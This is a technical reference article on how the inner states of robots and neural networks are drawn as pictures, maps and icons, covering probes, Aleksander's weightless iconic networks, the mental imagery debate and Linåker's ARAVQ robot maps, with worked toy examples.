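# Graphical and iconic displays of the inner states of robots and neural networks, and what they can show

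## What is a display of a machine's inner state?

A display of a machine's inner state is a picture, plot, map or set of icons that a program computes from the values inside a machine, for a person to look at. The machine may be a robot, or a neural network that runs on a computer and has no body. Its inner state is the set of values that its internal variables or artificial neurons hold at one moment. These values usually form a list of numbers, often far too long to read. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, count a few million in the first few layers of Inception v3, an image-recognition network. One of their figures illustrates why pictures are useful by showing the same lion as a block of raw computer code and as a photograph. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in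 time to escape.

Displays help programmers debug. When a robot keeps hitting a door frame, its programmer can check whether the frame is on the robot's map. Displays also help people supervise robots, since those who work beside a robot often cannot tell what it will do next. In *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of 175 papers, Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022) call this problem the "gulf of evaluation", a term from interface design for a machine giving people too little feedback to judge its state. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar but larger problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call it the "interpretability gap", the difference between what networks can do and what anyone understands of how they do it. Some displays also come from theories of mind. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine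 consciousness*, reviewed robots whose builders wanted to study imagination and internal models, and he expected that researchers would one day step through a conscious machine's states as a programmer steps through code in a debugger.

### From numbers to an impression

Mathematically, an inner state is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and it changes over time. A display is a function from that vector to an image. In the notation of van Wijk (2005), in *The Value of Visualization*, the image at time $t$ is

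$$I(t) = V(D, S, t)$$

where $D$ is the data (here, the inner state) and $S$ is the specification: the hardware, the drawing method and its settings. The data can be a single bit, so the small light that shows whether a device is on already counts. Then a person looks. Van Wijk writes the viewer's gain in knowledge as $dK/dt = P(I, K)$, which depends on the image, on what the viewer already knows ($K$) and on the viewer's powers of perception and thought ($P$). A physician gets more from a medical scan than a layperson does, and a colour-blind viewer gets less from a colourful plot. He offers the equations as shorthand, and nobody has a formula for $P$. They are still useful here, because they separate two places where an impression can drift away from the state: the drawing rule and the viewer.

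### A robot with eight sensors

Our example is a toy robot, a small disc on wheels. Eight sensors, evenly spaced around its rim, each give the distance in centimetres from the robot's centre to the nearest obstacle, up to 100. The robot is driving along a straight wall 20 cm to its left, with nothing else in range.

| Front | Front right | Right | Back right | Back | Back left | Left | Front left |
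|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 20 | 28 |

(The diagonal sensors give 28 because they meet the wall at a slant, and 20 × √2 is about 28.)

A small neural network steers the robot. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a positive or negative weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function to the total, and sends on the result, which is called its activation. Hidden units lie between the inputs and the outputs. Training automatically adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The designer therefore knows what each sensor and motor is for, but has assigned no meaning to the hidden units.

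Suppose this robot has three hidden units and that training has made their roles unusually easy to interpret. Unit A averages the nearness of obstacles over the three left-hand sensors, where nearness is 1 minus the distance in metres. Unit B does the same on the right, and unit C gives the nearness in front. Their activations are now 0.75, 0 and 0, and the motors receive only these three numbers. The whole inner state has eleven entries.

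Here are four displays of it. A bar chart shows every number as a bar, but few people would see a wall in it. A floor plan puts a dot at the measured distance in each sensor's direction and leaves out readings of 100. In this case, it shows three dots in a straight line on the robot's left. An icon shows a disc with a thick bar on every side where the reading is below 30, which here is only the left. A sentence reads, "Wall on the left, clear ahead."

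The floor plan depends on the angles of the sensors, although it looks like the most direct of the four. Those angles are not among the eleven numbers; the programmer put them into the drawing code. If a technician had swapped the cables of the left and front-left sensors, the same code would draw a crooked wall when the robot was driving along a straight one.

### Many states, one picture

Each of the icon's four sides either has a bar or doesn't, so there are 16 possible pictures. If each of the eight sensors gives a whole number from 1 to 100, the sensors alone have 100⁸ possible states, or ten thousand trillion. On average, 625 trillion different states share each picture. For example, the icon does not change if the wall moves from 20 cm to 25 cm away.

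Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, call such a change a "confuser". In their model a mapping $r$ takes the data to some representation in a computer, and a mapping $v$ takes the representation to an image. A confuser is a real change $\alpha$ in the data for which

$$v \circ r \circ \alpha = v \circ r$$

so that drawing the changed data gives the old picture. Their name for the opposite fault is a "hallucinator": the data stay the same, but a different way of storing them gives a different picture. Bar charts have this fault, because somebody has to choose the order of the bars. Units A, B and C have no natural order, and a chart that lists them as C, A, B has a peak in the middle where the original has a slope. A "misleader" is a striking change in the picture that stands for an unimportant change in the data. The toy icon has one of those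 too. When the left-hand reading drops from 30 cm to 29 cm, a whole wall pops into view.

The network itself can also lose detail before anyone draws anything. Suppose the front-left sensor reads 20 and the left one 28, because a box juts out ahead. Unit A averages the same three numbers in another order, so its output is again 0.75. Even a perfectly accurate plot of the hidden units would look the same beside the box as beside the wall, because the hidden units do not preserve the difference.

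### Four ways of making a display

The simplest way to display a machine's inner state is to plot variables that the designer named. Walker and colleagues' examples include a robot's heading, destination, intended path, laser range readings and battery status, drawn into the user's view of the real scene. Such a display needs little interpretation because each quantity already has a name. A neural network's hidden units have no such names, so they can't be displayed this way.

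Some inner states are already picture-like and need little conversion to be displayed. If a robot stores its surroundings as a grid of cells, with 1 for an obstacle and 0 for free space, a program only has to colour the cells. An inner state whose parts correspond to parts of what it represents is an iconic state. The engineer Igor Aleksander built a theory of machine consciousness around neural states that depict the world in roughly this way.

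Most states need a decoder, a program or trained network that turns an inner state into a picture or some other readable form. The toy floor plan comes from a hand-written decoder, in which a programmer spelled out the geometry. To get a trained decoder, researchers collect many inner states together with the images that belong to them, and then adjust a second network until its output for each state resembles the right image. No one has to know how the state encodes the scene, which is the attraction and also the risk. Alain and Bengio recall a theorem that sets a limit here, the data processing inequality. If the surroundings $X$ determine the state $Y$, and the picture $Z$ depends on the surroundings only through the state, then

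$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures the information that one quantity carries about another. No decoder can get more about the scene out of a state than the state contains. A trained decoder can still draw a crisp brick wall from a state that holds only "something on the left", if most of the walls in its training images were brick.

A probe is a small model that people train to read one stated property from an inner state. Alain and Bengio, who compare their probes to thermometers, used the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations of one layer by a table of weights, adds a constant, and converts the totals into a probability for each possible answer. They trained each probe separately, so that measuring never altered the network. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time and a probe near the output 31%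 of the time, with the error falling almost continuously in between. In a network for handwritten digits, a probe's error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% on layers whose weights were still random, so a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that the researcher has to choose the property in advance, so a probe provides information only about that property.

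The remaining way is to arrange many states by similarity instead of drawing a single one. Each state becomes a dot, and a program places the dots so that similar lists of numbers lie close together. Barez and colleagues trace this back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to follow a network's hidden units as it processed a sentence word by word. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

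Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, combined a trained decoder with a similarity plot. They recorded 256 activations from the network of a simulated robot arm that picks up a block. An encoder compressed each set of 256 into a code of 50 numbers, and a decoder learned to rebuild the original set from that code. They then plotted the codes in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar codes close together, and coloured each dot by what the arm was doing (approaching, grasping or retracting). They reported no clear grouping, but interpreted the places where one colour runs into the next as transitions between behaviours. That may be right, but the colours would also run together if the codes barely distinguished the behaviours, and the plot alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

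### Iconic and symbolic

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) uses "iconic" for internal copies of sensory input that keep the original's shape, a meaning that has little to do with the small pictograms on a screen. For example, the shapes that horses cast on the retina leave iconic representations, and a system can judge how alike two horses look by laying one representation over another. Icons alone are not enough to identify a horse, because they are too numerous and blend into one another. Identification needs a "categorical representation", an icon filtered down to the features that separate horses from everything else.

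A symbol, by contrast, has an arbitrary shape. The word "horse" does not look like a horse, and a program would run the same if "Q7" replaced the word everywhere. Harnad also requires that symbols combine by explicit rules into larger expressions, and that the whole system allow a consistent interpretation. For example, one can build "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

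In the toy robot, the ring of eight readings is iconic because neighbouring numbers stand for neighbouring directions, and a viewer who arranges them in a circle sees the outline of the surroundings. Unit A is closer to a categorical representation. A stored token WALL_LEFT would be a first step towards symbols, though a single token with no others to combine with would not pass Harnad's test.

Harnad argues that an iconic state needs an interpreter even though it resembles its object. Like the image in a camera, he says, it has no meaning of its own, and people supply any meaning they find in it. If he is right, a recognisable picture inside a machine is evidence of how the machine stores information, but it doesn't show whether the machine understands anything.

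### Four questions to ask of any display

1. Does the state carry what the picture shows? The toy state carries the distance to the wall. It does not carry the wall's colour, so a decoder that painted the wall white would be guessing. An accurate probe is evidence on this question, provided that the probe did not do the work itself.

2. Does the machine use it? The floor plan shows correctly which of the three left-hand sensors is closest to an obstacle, but unit A averages that detail away before the motors receive anything, so it has no effect on the steering. Pitsillos and colleagues offer better evidence of use. They gave the part of the system that chooses the arm's next behaviour nothing but the 50-number codes, and it reached about 80% success after some 700 practice episodes, against 2,000 for the original version. It could clearly work from the codes. The encoder went on changing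 during that training, however, so the dots in the earlier plot are not quite the codes that the arm ended up with. To settle the question for a given machine, researchers usually have to intervene, that is, change the state on purpose and watch whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

3. What does the display leave out? The icon drops every distance, and the floor plan drops the hidden units. Sometimes that is the point, since a driver does not need eleven numbers. It becomes a problem when a viewer takes the absence of something from the picture for its absence from the machine.

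4. What does the display add? The sensor angles in the floor plan came from the programmer. So would a solid line through the three dots, which many programmers would draw to make the wall easier to see. The dots are 20 cm apart, and the robot has no reading for the space between them. There could be a gap there.

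## Can an inner state itself be a picture?

Igor Aleksander, who worked at Imperial College London, wanted whole machines to run on iconic states because he thought a machine could not be conscious of a world without them. In *Designing Conscious Systems*, Aleksander (2009) calls an inner state "phenomenal" if it is responsible for the system's behaviour by reflecting properties of the real world. The pictures on his screens are mostly evidence about whether a state reflects the world, rather than whether it drives behaviour.

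### A neuron that looks things up

Unlike the toy robot's units, Aleksander's neurons have no weights, hence the name "weightless". Each one is a small memory. It takes in a fixed number of zeros and ones and puts out a single zero or one. During training it stores rows, and each row pairs an input pattern with the output that should follow. Afterwards it compares any new input with all its rows and gives the output of the closest. Closeness here means Hamming distance, the number of places in which two strings of bits differ, so 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. If the rows are pairs $(x_j, b_j)$, the output for an input $x$ is

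$$z(x) = b_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \, d_H(x, x_j)$$

If the closest rows disagree, the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. In *Learning State Prediction Using a Weightless Neural Explorer* (Aleksander and Morton, 2014), the output is also random when even the closest row is further away than a limit chosen by the experimenter. *Phenomenal Weightless Machines* (Aleksander and Morton, 2009) describes a version in which every entry in the table starts out as "random", so a network of untrained neurons flickers. An entry goes back to "random" if later training contradicts it.

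### Training a network to hold a pattern

Iconic training teaches such neurons to reproduce the pattern a sensor delivers. The designer provides one neuron for each element of the pattern and runs a "teaching" line from each element to its neuron. At each training step, every neuron stores a row containing its current inputs and the value on its teaching line, so neuron 12, for example, learns to output the value of element 12.

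Feedback makes this more than copying. Some or all of a neuron's inputs come from the other neurons, so its rows record what it should output when the others are in a certain state. Aleksander and Morton train the network, often with noise on the outside input, so that each pattern leads back to itself. The pattern then becomes an attractor, a state the network moves into from nearby states and stays in.

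A 3 by 3 grid is large enough to show this. Number the cells 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, with one neuron per cell. The two training patterns are a vertical bar (cells 2, 5 and 8 on) and a horizontal bar (cells 4, 5 and 6 on). To keep the arithmetic short, each neuron receives the outputs of only three others, and the sensory pattern acts only through the teaching lines. The corner neurons are off in both bars and the centre neuron is on in both, so those five have only one answer to give. The other four have to choose:

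| Neuron | Receives | Row stored for the vertical bar | Row stored for the horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 001 → 1 | 110 → 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 011 → 0 | 001 → 1 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 8 | 101 → 0 | 010 → 1 |
| 8 | 3, 6, 9 | 000 → 1 | 010 → 0 |

Now disconnect the sensor and start the network in a damaged state, a vertical bar without its top cell. All nine neurons update together.

```
start     step 1    step 2
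. . .     . # .     . # .
. # .     # # .     . # .
. # .     . # .     . # .
```

In the first step neuron 2 receives 001, its row for the vertical bar, and fills the gap. Neuron 6 also receives 001, which is one place away from 101 and two away from 010, so it stays off. Neuron 4 receives 001 from different cells, but in its table that row stands for the horizontal bar, so it wrongly switches on. By the second step the top cell is on again, so neuron 4 receives 011 and switches off. After that nothing changes. The network has rebuilt the bar from its stored rows, with no bar in front of the sensor.

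But when the same network starts with only the centre cell on, it alternates forever between that dot and a plus sign, though it was trained on neither. A viewer could easily mistake the plus sign for an act of imagination, but it is an accidental result of how the neurons are connected. If every neuron received all nine outputs, the damaged bar would recover in one step. The dot would be equally far from both bars, and the four undecided neurons would flip at random until one bar happened to be closer.

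### The Neural Representation Modeller

Aleksander's group built and observed its networks in the Neural Representation Modeller (NRM, formerly Magnus), a program designed by Barry Dunmall. In *Models Consciousness*, Aleksander (2004) compares it to the construction toy Meccano, as a kit for modelling brain regions. The user connects blocks of neurons, and a window for each block shows its state as an image, with one point per neuron.

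In *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, Aleksander shows general readers a screenshot of a model of the visual system with its "eyes" closed. An awareness area displays a face that the memory block has produced at random. When the eyes open, the area displays the face in front of the system instead. The program also indicates in words whether the system is seeing or imagining.

NRM's windows need no trained decoder, because the drawing rule does little more than place each neuron at the point with the same row and column. Its pictures are therefore better evidence of what the state carries than most of the displays this reference covers.

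In a larger example, Aleksander trained a network of 144 by 144 neurons on a sequence of pictures of Betty, a crow at Oxford University, bending a rod into a tool and using it to lift a canister of food out of a jar. Each neuron took half its inputs from random points in the input picture and half from randomly chosen other neurons. After training, a picture of the jar, canister and rod set off a run of internal states that replayed the solution, while a picture of an empty jar led to a different run in which nothing happened. Aleksander describes the replay as an imagined future action, but it reproduces the whole successful attempt from the training pictures, so the network did not have to work out that bending the rod would help.

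### Predicting the next picture

The 2014 simulation requires a little more than replay. One network represents the "world" and another represents the "entity" that explores it. The world is a 9 by 9 array in which a black square, 3 cells wide, marks the entity's position. The square has nine possible positions, and the edges wrap around, so a square that moves up from the top row reappears at the bottom. The entity's network also has 81 neurons, and it must show each picture one step before the world does.

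Each training step has four parts:

1. A small generator picks an action at random. Up, down, left and right each have a probability of 1/8, and standing still has a probability of 1/2.
2. The entity network, which receives the chosen action as well as the current picture, produces its prediction, and the experimenters record it.
3. The world carries out the action.
4. Iconic training stores the world's new picture as the right answer.

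In the first ten steps the network predicted the right picture three times, and seven of its ten predictions showed a proper square in a legal position. Over ten runs of ten steps each, the scores were typically 3, 5, 7, 4, 9, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10. Aleksander and Morton conclude that after 70 steps the entity can predict the effects of its own actions.

As a baseline, a network that only copied the current picture would average five out of ten, because the square stands still half the time. The network may have memorised the combinations of position and action. There are only 45, and the scores do not separate those it had already met from new ones. It had enough memory to do this, since each of its 81 neurons stores one row of 82 bits per training step, or 464,940 bits in total over 70 steps.

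Cutting the connections slowed the learning. With 40 inputs per neuron instead of 81, the network needed 17 runs to reach full accuracy. With 10 inputs, it took 37 runs, and specks of noise remained in the predicted pictures (about 6% on average). With 5 inputs, it failed before reaching full prediction.

The generator went on choosing at random throughout. However good the predicted picture became, it had no influence on where the square went next.

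### What depiction demands about location

In 2003 Aleksander and Dunmall published five axioms of being conscious, derived from introspection and meant as a specification for engineers. The first is that I feel as if I am in the middle of an "out there" world. Aleksander calls a design that captures this "depictive". To satisfy the axiom, the system must have a separate code for each of the smallest events in the world that it is to distinguish, combine those codes into larger patterns as the events combine, and lock signals about what is there to signals about where it is.

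Muscle signals supply the information about where things are. In Aleksander and Morton's example, an eye looks at the nose of a face, and a patch of neurons labelled (0, 0) learns what the eye sees. Then the eye moves to the ear, at (1, 0). If the same patch also learned the ear, the network would have no record of which was where. So the signal that moved the eye also selects a different patch, labelled (1, 0), and the inner state can grow larger than what the eye takes in at one glance. Larger movements, such as a turn of the head, change the state of the same neurons instead of selecting new ones. Aleksander lists about a dozen studies as evidence that brains do something similar, including recordings from visual areas where activity depends on the direction of gaze.

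By this standard, a neuron stands for a place because of its link to a movement, not because of its position in an NRM window.

### The quarrel over mental images

Psychologists had been arguing for decades over a very similar question about people. Stephen Kosslyn held that when someone visualises a scene, the mind uses a depictive representation, which he defined more strictly than Aleksander does. Each part of it must stand for a part of the object, and the distances between its parts must correspond to the distances between the parts of the object. These distances need not be in physical space. Kosslyn's computer model used a matrix, a table of cells addressed by row and column, which he called a "functional" space.

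His best-known evidence came from an experiment in which people memorised a map, pictured it, and shifted their attention from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer the shift took.

Zenon Pylyshyn, the main critic, thought that these people were imitating what it would be like to look across a real map. In one of his experiments, he asked people to picture lights on the map, with one light going on as another went off. The time they took then did not depend on the distance between the lights. He argued that if the format of the image caused the delay, changing what people imagined should not have removed it.

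Pylyshyn's argument about the matrix in *Seeing and Visualizing* applies directly to displays. He points out that cells (25, 43) and (25, 44) are two separate registers in a computer's memory, and that a program can fetch either by name at any time. They are neighbours only to someone who thinks of the matrix as a surface. A modeller can add a rule that makes the program pass through every cell between two locations, but could just as well add that rule to a list of sentences about the scene. On a real surface nobody has to add it, because covering a distance $d$ at speed $v$ always takes a time $t = d/v$.

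*The Imagery Debate*, a philosophical paper on Kosslyn's position, takes a middle view. It argues that the idea of depictive representation in a nervous system is intelligible in principle, but that Kosslyn's model keeps it intelligible only by giving up its power to explain.

Kosslyn's better answer was that several areas of the visual cortex are laid out like the field of view, with neighbouring points in the scene activating neighbouring spots of tissue. These areas often become active when people visualise, and damage to them impairs imagery. He said that space in these areas literally represents space. Pylyshyn replied that activity there doesn't show that the layout explains the experimental results, and that mental images, unlike a flat map tied to the eye, seem to have depth and to extend behind the head. Kosslyn regards the matter as settled in his favour. Slezak, in *What Happened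 to the Imagery Debate?*, saw no progress at all, and added that Pylyshyn's appeal to background knowledge only indicates where a theory might be found.

The dispute separates two claims that the word "picture" combines. One is that each part of a state stands for one part of a scene, and the other is that the arrangement of those parts affects how the system processes them. The first can be true without the second. It is hard to find out whether the arrangement has this effect in a brain, but in a simulated network one can check by reading the wiring list.

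### Shuffling the screen

Go back to the nine neurons and leave every wire and every stored row alone. Change only the drawing code, so that the top row of the window shows neurons 7, 2 and 4, the middle row 9, 6 and 1, and the bottom row 8, 3 and 5. Here is the repair of the damaged bar again, in both windows:

```
            start     step 1    step 2
original    . . .     . # .     . # .
            . # .     # # .     . # .
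            . # .     . # .     . # .
```

shuffled    . . .     . # #     . # .
            . . .     . . .     . . .
            # . #     # . #     # . #
```

The network goes through the same states and settles after the same two steps. If a motor were connected to neuron 2, it would start at the same moment. Yet nobody watching the lower window would say the machine was remembering a vertical bar. This is one of Kindlmann and Scheidegger's hallucinators, except that here the drawing order produces the original picture as much as the shuffled one. Daniel Dennett made a related point about the monitor of Shakey, an early robot.

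Different wiring could make the layout a fact about the machine. Suppose each neuron received inputs only from the cells directly beside, above and below it. Shuffling the window would still not change the behaviour, but an observer could undo the shuffle using the wiring list, which would show which neurons were neighbours. With random wiring, or with every neuron connected to every other, the list contains no such information.

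The 2014 network does have some spatial structure, though less than its window suggests. The square only ever appears in nine positions that don't overlap, so once the network has learned, its 81 neurons fall into nine groups of nine, and all the neurons in a group switch on and off together. An observer with a shuffled window could find those groups by watching, and could then use the effects of "left" and "up" to work out how the groups lie next to one another. Within a group, however, the neurons' behaviour does not distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right. The window draws the group as a square of 3 by 3 points, but any other arrangement of those nine points would fit the neurons' behaviour equally well.

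### What Aleksander could answer

He would probably accept all of this. His published networks have random connections, and he describes the state that results from training as a "sampling" of the input, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a likeness. *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness* (Gamez, 2014), a review of a book by Aleksander and Morton, says that iconic learning does not require a neat picture in the network, only that the data map onto the neurons in an "arbitrary but consistent way". For Aleksander and Morton, the important contrast is between an iconic state and a code in which a single neuron stands for a whole object. A shuffled iconic state still has parts that stand for parts of the object, so a lost part can be restored. On their account, location comes from the lock between vision and movement, which shuffling does not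 affect.

That seems right, but it creates a problem for Aleksander's claim that showing the states on a screen is useful because people can compare them with their own introspection and judge their quality. If any consistent mapping will do, the comparison depends on an arrangement that is irrelevant under the theory. A viewer would rate the same state of the same network highly in the ordered window and poorly in the shuffled one. The machine has an iconic state, as this reference uses the term, but the picture appears only when somebody lays the values out in the right order. In the larger simulations, the drawing code does that.

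The simulations also leave much of the theory untested. The 2014 world has no eye and no gaze. It shows the black square from above, as an outside observer would see it, so it does not involve the locking that the first axiom requires. Aleksander calls the crow network only "quasi-phenomenal" for a similar reason, because it gives a third-person view. Even when a model includes a block for movement signals, Gamez warns that labelling it "motor data" is not enough to make the state depictive. He would like a mathematical measure instead.

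The models also differ from human vision in scale. According to Gamez, those in the book typically use a layer of 98 by 98 neurons and black-and-white images, while human vision spreads different kinds of information over many separate maps. Aleksander himself says that recall becomes less accurate as a network learns more states.

The second half of his definition, that the state should be responsible for behaviour, has the least support. In the 2014 simulation, an experimenter could overwrite the entity's state with a square in any position, and the next action would still be random. The mobile robot in Aleksander's 2004 slides would be a fairer test, since it depicts the world from its own point of view, attends to a colour of interest, and fetches its target. An experimenter could set its neurons to the state that normally accompanies a red object on the left, with no such object in the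 room, and see which way it turned.

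## How is a robot's stored experience drawn as a map?

A robot driving around a building senses its surroundings a little at a time, so its memory of them is usually more like a log than a picture. Researchers can turn this log into a floor plan. In the early 2000s several groups did this, mostly in simulation, with the Khepera, a small round robot with eight infrared distance sensors and two separately driven wheels. They used a method developed by Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson at the University of Skövde in Sweden.

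### From readings to concepts

A robot's sensor readings arrive many times a second, and along a straight wall each is nearly the same as the last. To save memory, Linåker and Niklasson's program keeps one typical reading for each kind of situation and records only which situation the robot is in and for how long. *Sensory Flow Segmentation using a Resource Allocating Vector Quantizer* (Linåker and Niklasson, 2000) describes an early version. *Unsupervised On-line Data Reduction for Memorisation and Learning in Mobile Robotics* (Linåker, 2003) describes the full version, the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer (ARAVQ). A vector quantizer replaces each incoming list of numbers with the closest entry in a short table. In the ARAVQ, the table can grow and its entries can shift.

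The input $x(t)$ at time step $t$ is a list of ten numbers, eight from the distance sensors and two from the wheels, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table $M$ starts out empty. Once the program has collected $n$ inputs, it does the following at every step:

1. It averages the last $n$ inputs to smooth out noise:

$$\bar{x}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} x(t-i)$$

2. It computes $d_{\bar{x}}(t)$, the mean distance between those inputs and their average. If this is no more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the situation counts as stable.

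3. It computes $d_M(t)$, the mean distance between each of those inputs and the table entry closest to it. If the average would fit the inputs better than the table does, by at least $\delta$, the situation counts as novel.

4. If the situation is both stable and novel, it adds $\bar{x}(t)$ to the table as a new entry. The two tests combine into one:

$$d_{\bar{x}}(t) \le \min\big(\varepsilon,\; d_M(t) - \delta\big)$$

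5. It picks the entry closest to the average as the winner:

$$\mathrm{win}(t) = \arg\min_j \lVert \bar{x}(t) - m_j \rVert$$

6. If the winner is already within a fixed limit of the average, it moves the winner slightly closer, at a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\Delta m_{\mathrm{win}} = \alpha\,\big(\bar{x}(t) - m_{\mathrm{win}}\big)$$

While the table is empty, the program sets $d_M$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$, so the first stable stretch always becomes an entry. The stability test prevents a single faulty reading from creating an entry, and the novelty test keeps the table from filling up with near-copies. The limit in step 6 stops an entry from drifting each time the robot passes from one situation to another. The 2000 version had no step 6 and used $n = 10$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

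Linåker illustrates the process with a single noisy signal that averages 0.3 until step 50 and 0.7 after that. The program adds an entry near 0.3 at step 5. At about step 55 it adds another at 0.678, which is a little low because of the noise and the averaging. By step 100, the updates have moved that entry to 0.697.

Later papers call the entries "concepts". In one simulation, a fixed program steered the robot along the walls of two rooms joined by a short corridor, and the ARAVQ formed three concepts during the first lap. People could name them wall, corner and corridor by looking at where each one was the closest match to the robot's sensor readings. An earlier neural network by Stefano Nolfi and Jun Tani needed more than 300 laps to divide the route in the same way, and the experimenter had to set the number of categories beforehand.

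Linåker then put a bend in the corridor. The ARAVQ added a concept for it on the first pass. Nolfi and Tani's system, given a fourth category, usually used it for common readings halfway between wall and corner, because it minimised the total error and the bend made up very little of each lap. This matters for a map because a robot also passes doorways and junctions quickly.

### What one lap leaves behind

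In a plain rectangular room, the robot ended up with these three concepts. Higher sensor values mean closer obstacles. Sensor 6 points to the right, and sensors 1 to 3 are at zero throughout.

| Concept | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Left wheel | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Right adjust | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
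| Corner | 0.06 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The "right adjust" concept exists because the steering program turns too far at corners and then has to steer back towards the wall. It records a habit of the robot, so a robot with a better steering program might never form it in the same room. Its stored right-wheel value of 0.64 means a setting of just under 3 on the robot's scale of −10 to 10. The robot never made this movement, because the steering program only uses −2, 2 and 5. The concept has blended moments of steering right with moments of going straight.

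The program stores the lap as a list of concept labels, each with a repeat count. The list for this room begins with 169 steps of one concept, followed by runs of 26, 14 and 17 steps. A whole lap of 702 steps takes 16 entries, a compression of roughly 44 to 1 by Linåker's count. Counted as individual numbers, 7,020 readings shrink to 62 (16 labels, 16 counts and 30 values in the table). A more complicated room needed five concepts and 45 entries for 1,866 steps.

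### Playing the list back

Linåker draws a map from the list by inverting it, working back from the stored codes to the readings and movements they stand for. The drawing program undoes the scaling and converts each sensor value into a distance, using a table of how strongly the sensors respond to an obstacle at each distance. It places a simulated robot on an empty page and draws the wall where the sensors would have detected it. Then it moves the robot one step at the stored wheel speeds and draws again. It repeats this the number of times given by the count, then goes on to the next entry.

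The movement follows from simple geometry. If the wheels are a distance $W$ apart and roll $v_L$ and $v_R$ in one step, the robot's heading $\theta$ (in radians) and position $(x, y)$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{v_R - v_L}{W}, \qquad (\Delta x, \Delta y) = \frac{v_L + v_R}{2}\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

This produced a recognisable rectangle for the rectangular room, and after 702 steps the drawn robot was back where it had started. The drawing of the complicated room was also close to the original. Linåker finds this remarkable because none of the inputs contains the robot's position. He attributes it partly to the averaging of the wheel speeds and partly to the absence of noise in the replay.

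The drawing for the robot's first lap was much worse. The readings at the first corner were not stable enough, so the program treated them as noise and formed no concept for a corner until the robot reached the next one. The drawn path therefore missed a turn and did not return to its start. The display was useful for debugging here because a missing corner is easier to see in a floor plan than in a list of labels and counts.

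The drawing program, not the list, supplies the map's geometry, as it did for the toy robot's floor plan. Here that geometry includes the wheel spacing and the table of distances as well as the sensor angles. Suppose the robot follows one side of a thin partition, goes around the rest of the room, and comes back along the other side. The two stretches are next to each other on the map, but they may be 30 entries apart in the list, and nothing in the list marks them as neighbours. A robot could work out that they are close by doing the same calculations on its own list, but Linåker's robot had no procedure for this.

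Linåker's circular room shows how much the experimenter may have to add to a robot's stored experience to draw a map. One concept covered the whole wall, and the program records an entry only when the concept changes, so the list stayed empty however many laps the robot drove. To get a picture, he replayed the single concept for 900 steps, although a real lap took about 850. The drawing shows a round room with a definite size. The concept determines how tightly the path curves, but the robot had stored nothing to indicate that it ever returned to the same place.

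### A loop that misses its start

Suppose a robot drives around a square with sides of 1 m, turning left by exactly 90 degrees at each corner, and that its memory holds each turn as 88 degrees. The drawing program then draws the four sides at headings of 0, 88, 176 and 264 degrees. Adding them up puts the end of the path 6.7 cm behind the start and 7.5 cm to its left, so the gap is

$$\sqrt{6.7^2 + 7.5^2} \approx 10\ \text{cm}$$

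After the fourth turn, the drawn robot faces 352 degrees instead of 360. If it goes around again, the gap grows to 20 cm and the heading error doubles to 16 degrees.

Several different faults could produce this drawing, and not all of them are in the robot's memory, which contains wheel speeds and counts but no angles. Suppose the robot turns 2 degrees per step, so that a 90-degree corner takes 45 steps. If the program files the last step under "wall" because it looks more like wall-following, the stored count is 44, and the corner is drawn as 88 degrees because of an error in the memory. If the count is correct but the programmer has entered a wheel spacing 2.3% too large, which is just over 1 mm for wheels 50 mm apart, the equation above also gives 88 degrees, but the error is entirely in the drawing. If the wheels slipped on the floor, the error is already in the readings before they are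 stored or drawn.

An experimenter can tell the first two cases apart by keeping the raw readings from one lap and drawing them with the same program. If the raw readings give a closed square and the compressed list does not, the compression caused the gap. If both leave a 10 cm gap, the cause is probably the drawing program's settings or slipping wheels, and measuring the wheel spacing again is a good first check.

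A closed loop can also be inaccurate. If the memory held the four turns as 88, 92, 88 and 92 degrees, the path would end exactly where it began, with the right heading, but the map would show the room as a slightly squashed diamond. A programmer who knows that the robot has returned to its start could make the program close the gap by adding 2 degrees at each corner. This would improve the map, but the programmer would have supplied the knowledge that the start and end are the same place.

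### Using the list without the map

The robot can use its list to detect changes in its surroundings without any of this geometry. Linåker had a Khepera robot patrol an arena with movable walls and compare each new sequence of labels and counts with a stored lap. It sounded an alarm when he closed, added, moved or widened a doorway. It did not detect that the widened doorway started early, because the corridor before it was long and the robot allowed more variation in longer counts, where wheel slip and noise add up. It detected the change only when the doorway went on for too long. When he added another open doorway shortly before the widened one, the robot detected the change sooner.

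The robot's stored experience specifies a doorway's position more precisely when another landmark comes just before it. An inverted map doesn't show this difference because it draws all doorways with equally sharp edges.

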